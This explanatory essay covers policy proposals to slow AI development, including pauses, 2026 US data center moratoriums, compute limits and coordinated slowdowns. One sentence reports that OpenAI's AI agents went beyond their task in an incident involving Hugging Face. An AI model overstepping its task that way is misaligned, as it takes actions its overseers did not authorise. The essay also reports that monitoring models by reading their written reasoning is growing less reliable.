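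Grace's two views don't contradict each other, since she did not say that ignorant rules were the best kind. She hoped that people could keep using narrow AI systems, such as those for medicine, without building dangerous ones. But a blunt rule would hold back some narrow systems too, and the American record on nuclear power suggests that such losses can be large. Anyone who relies on her argument about obstruction has to account for these losses.

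The worry that a rule might advertise the method it restricts seems weaker now than it was in 2022. Developers already know that large training runs produce more capable systems, so they would learn nothing new from a rule aimed at large runs. The worry would still apply to a new and little-known method, because many researchers might first hear of it through a public ban.

### A flawed rule or none

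In 2023, LessWrong users debated whether campaigning for AI regulation might do more harm than good. One feared that governments would learn only that AI is powerful and treat it as a weapon that also makes money. They would keep it from criminals and invest heavily in it, but nobody would guard against the danger from AI itself. Another user replied that flawed rules are usually better than none, because they get people used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. This user did not defend rules that plainly make matters worse, and expected AI to advance slowly enough for later rules to build on the early ones.

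Bostrom was less confident that a first rule leads to a better second one. If a pause comes too early, he wrote, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when one would help. This was one of 14 ways he thought a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Badly designed rules might produce "safety theater", in which companies tick boxes, useful products come out later and the real risks stay the same. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Enforcement might require a strong system of control that makes the world more totalitarian, and a short pause could become a permanent ban. He also listed displacement, overhang and several kinds of political backlash.

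A LessWrong commenter called most of the list straw men, arguing that token compliance, work moved abroad, military exemptions and cheating are all ways of failing to get a pause and don't show that speeding up would be any safer. The commenter said a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, leaving no overhang, and would last until there was a global consensus on lifting it. The commenter also pointed out that governments already control nuclear material without totalitarianism, and argued that large data centers are no harder to control.

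This is a fair defence of a complete, worldwide pause. It is a much weaker defence of the rules Grace had in mind, which people who know little about AI would write, probably one country at a time. Such rules are likely to have gaps and exemptions, so their supporters should expect the failures on Bostrom's list as part of the result.

Bostrom preferred a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thought a law allowing AGI only once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials could struggle to write sensible standards precisely enough.

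Carlsmith wants governments to attempt something like this anyway. He argued that a system of restraint should stop dangerous work, let safety research and harmless uses continue, and have a way to approve further development once it is safe enough, which he called "green-lighting". Developers would have to make their case again at each new level of capability. He doubted that a total halt could last for decades, so he wanted researchers to use the time to study real AI systems. He also thought that governments would be less likely to adopt a halt with no plan for ending it.

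This kind of discernment also creates a security risk between rival countries. Inspectors cannot judge whether an American system is safe without learning how it works, and if some of them secretly work for China, the methods may soon reach Chinese developers. Any hidden projects would then advance faster, which would shorten the time the agreement could gain. A plain halt avoids this risk because nobody has to submit a new system for approval. Carlsmith conceded that anything other than a plain global halt might prove too complicated, at least at first, and that such a halt could still be worth it if further progress were dangerous enough.

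## The argument in the pause and data center debates

One LessWrong reviewer judged *Let's think about slowing down AI* to be among the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer found its influence hard to measure but guessed it was large. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others in the AI safety community changed strategy, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. Some of them might have changed course anyway, because ChatGPT had come out about three weeks earlier. The review covered the post as a whole and did not single out the passage on obstruction. Carlsmith also cites the post, but on arms races.

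The reviewer was uneasy about what followed, because most of the arguments that had caught on were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or harm to romantic relationships, and anyone who accepted them would, in the reviewer's view, have to oppose a huge share of technological progress. The reviewer thought that working with people who hold such views was probably still a good idea, but that allies find it hard to keep their beliefs separate.

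By 2026 this had become a practical choice. Americans were organising against data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI systems, and most opponents had reasons unrelated to AI risk.

### What the restrictions cover

By late July 2026, at least 100 American localities had approved moratoriums on data centers and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The most common worries in polls were environmental damage, costs and having a huge facility nearby. A Fox News poll cited in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

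These restrictions are the closest current test of Grace's argument. People who want lower electricity bills are limiting something that AI developers need, and they are not trying to pick out its dangerous uses. The best-known measures differ in size and duration:

| Measure | Data centers covered | End of the pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Over 20 megawatts with high-performance racks or liquid cooling, plus any used to develop or run AI at scale | When Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation | Little support in Congress by late July 2026 |
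| Maine's L.D. 307 | 20 megawatts or more | November 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April 2026 |
| New York's executive order | 50 megawatts or more, for state environmental permits | After up to a year | Governor issued it in July 2026 |

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that covered data centers starting at 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order because it was faster, and kept negotiating over the bill, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills said she would have signed L.D. 307 if it had exempted one project with strong local support in the town of Jay.

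Most of the proposals in other states have little to do with AI risk. Urwin (2026), in *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, described a Maryland bill that would halt new data centers until lawmakers passed rules requiring each one to have its own gas or nuclear plant nearby, large enough to power it. A company that met those requirements could still train any AI model it wanted.

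Sanders is unusual in having AI risk in mind, and one of his bill's conditions for ending the pause is that the government review AI products before release. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge listed several others: protection against higher electricity rates, a community veto over data centers, an end to subsidies for them and union labour requirements. A dispute about unions could therefore prolong the pause long after Congress had agreed on how to review AI. Congress could impose the pause without understanding much about AI, but it would need to understand a good deal to design the review that helps to end it.

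Purser also objected that the bill covers too much. Ordinary business and cloud data centers can have the same power levels and racks as AI sites, and AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

### What opponents have stopped

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. Cancellations alone had passed $260 billion for the year by early October, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

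These large sums are a poor measure of how much computing power AI developers have lost. Data Center Watch's figures include projects that are delayed rather than cancelled, and a company that one town turns away may build in another.

Many projects were also in trouble for other reasons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm, that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction in February, though a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Shortages of power and grid equipment were partly to blame. If a site has to wait two years for a grid connection, a one-year moratorium may add no further delay, just as a short delay to one of the faster inputs adds none overall in the ten-input example.

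The counts can also omit losses. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) noted that governments had begun restricting data centers before anyone proposed one. If a company avoids a state for this reason, there is no canceled project to count.

### How developers can make up the loss

Existing data centers keep running during a moratorium, and Brookings expected no slowdown in projects already under way. A LessWrong critic of Sanders's proposal added that companies could spend their money on research using the computers they already have, or on power supplies for when construction resumes. The critic guessed that even a year's freeze on construction might delay frontier AI by only months.

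Developers can also build elsewhere. One developer that met opposition in Memphis moved its project across the state line, where it would affect the same people's air and water. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* uses this case to argue for a national pause. Purser expected a national pause to push construction abroad. She thought this had happened when Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. To prevent such a shift, the Sanders bill would restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules. Purser objected that this would use up American influence over the chip supply on labour and environmental demands other countries do not share.

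Singapore is small enough that its neighbours could easily absorb the data centers it turned away, but it would be harder to find room elsewhere for those the United States turned away. Purser mentioned a forecast that data center capacity in the Middle East would grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts over five years. That increase is only about a fifth of the capacity Sightline found stalled worldwide in a single year. A national pause would probably prevent some construction altogether, whereas a county's ban may only move it.

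Better methods can also replace missing computing power. Carlsmith used a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused and a rival with a tenth of its computing power kept going, the rival would need methods ten times as efficient to catch up. That would take about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A rival with a hundredth of the computing power would need about four and a half years. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months for each halving, so the rival with a tenth of the computing power might catch up in as little as 17 months or take nearly four years.

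By the same rough arithmetic, if a moratorium left developers with a fifth less computing power than they would otherwise have had, better methods would make up the difference in under three months. If it left them with half as much, that would take eight months.

Even those delays may now be overestimates. Carlsmith notes that AI systems that do AI research could improve methods faster than has happened so far. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code does not guarantee better methods, but if it helps methods improve faster, developers can make up for a shortage of computing power sooner than the 2024 estimate implies.

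However, researchers need computing power to find better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to correlate with access to computing power, a pattern he has watched since about 2017. Carlsmith likewise expects methods to improve more slowly if researchers can run fewer experiments. A serious shortage would therefore delay developers longer than the arithmetic suggests.

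A few months seems a reasonable guess for how long a strict national moratorium would delay AI. The measures now in force probably cause a much shorter delay, because they leave most of the country open. Grace expected poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on net but did not say by how much, so even a delay of weeks would fit her claim. That would be much shorter than the delays of a year or more that she thought regulation often causes.

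### Allies with different reasons

The LessWrong critic worried more about politics than about the short delay. The critic found common complaints about data centers' water and energy use unconvincing, and feared that the public would come to associate AI safety with those complaints and with left-wing populism. Opponents could then dismiss better rules as more of the same. Ideally, the critic wanted the bill to get Washington to take a pause seriously and then fail.

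Purser thought a bill led by progressives might turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties, or might prompt Republicans to think harder about governing AI. She also wanted to know what Congress would do with the extra time. She would rather Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund a government institute with the authority to test frontier models.

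One of her readers defended the bill as coalition building. The reader argued that people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI risk if it came from someone who took their concerns seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign to build more housing, in which property developers, libertarians and socialists work together even though some of them detest each other.

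One LessWrong user did not consider data center moratoriums good policy but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for a stake in it. For instance, the user might ask a relative who was a county commissioner to add a clause to a local ban, forbidding AI companies to ship untested models to the county. It didn't matter to the user whether the county had the power to do this, because the aim was to get people thinking about what an untested model is.

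Someone in the same discussion pointed out that if the data center goes elsewhere, a resident who objects to noise or water use has won, but an ally who fears AI has gained nothing, and may be worse off if the new site is beyond the reach of local laws.

So far the restrictions have not become a purely left-wing cause. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan in 2026, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Their support is evidence against the fear of a partisan backlash, at least for data centers. There is less evidence that the coalition has helped the case for stopping AI. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, none embraced it. One pollster suggested they may have been waiting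 for the midterm elections, but candidates in those elections had already backed data center pauses.

### Slowdowns that require judgment

Other proposals try to stop dangerous work more precisely, and they appeal partly as an alternative to blunt rules. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends preparing now, partly because a backlash against AI might otherwise produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers. The proposals differ considerably in how much discernment they need.

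Enforcing a treaty that limits computing power would take relatively little discernment. Inspectors would have to find large stocks of advanced chips and measure how much computation they perform, but would not have to decide whether any particular model was dangerous. The limit would have to keep falling, though, because improved methods need less computing power to reach the same performance. If methods improve at the rate Carlsmith used, a limit left unchanged for two years would by then allow performance that had required eight times as much computing power at the start.

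Inspectors would also struggle to detect secret work on algorithms. Carlsmith thought the United States could become confident that China was not building new data centers, but much less confident that no hidden team was improving algorithms. Ruling that out would take surveillance he found very frightening. He guessed that a large group of countries could still rely on limits on computing power for at least a few years.

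A pause can also depend on what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models and stop some of their work if they find dangerous capabilities. Enforcement ranges from public pressure alone in the mildest version to law in the strictest. Under any version, someone must design tests that reveal a dangerous ability before it causes harm.

OpenAI carried out a small pause of this kind on its own in the summer of 2026, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's AI agents had also recently gone beyond their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one type on hold. As it moved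 suspended work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. That order limits the harm to safety work, and a blunt rule could not have set it.

Even experts may lack the discernment that such a pause requires. Pachocki wrote that it was getting harder to understand exactly how capable AI systems are. OpenAI mainly checks on its models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and he reported that the company could rely on this less and less. He still wants mandatory safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hopes that developers will slow down voluntarily until these exist.

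Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar on 12 September. Under his plan, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes it, outside evaluators would have offices, badges and laptops inside each leading company. He also hopes for an international "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves, though he expects this to be harder to agree on than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

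Enforcing a speed limit would require finding out how much AI research AI systems are doing and how much this speeds up their improvement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies the same problem for its preferred rule, a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year. The assessors would need to recognise when a company's staff were using AI to automate research, and then estimate the probability of catastrophe. The project warns that this may be difficult to do competently.

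Developers must also trust one another to comply. In June, Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune reported. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, according to Fortune (2026).

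Such plans have much less popular appeal than a fight over electricity bills. The writer Robin Sloan liked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, but said in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) that the issue had "absolutely no political red meat whatsoever". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of the other leading companies did endorse Amodei's general direction within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin without waiting for the government. Amodei had already conceded that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

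A coordinated slowdown is also easy to obstruct, because it has many parts that must work together. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. If the courts side with the plaintiffs, they could block the companies' coordination without deciding whether AI is dangerous.
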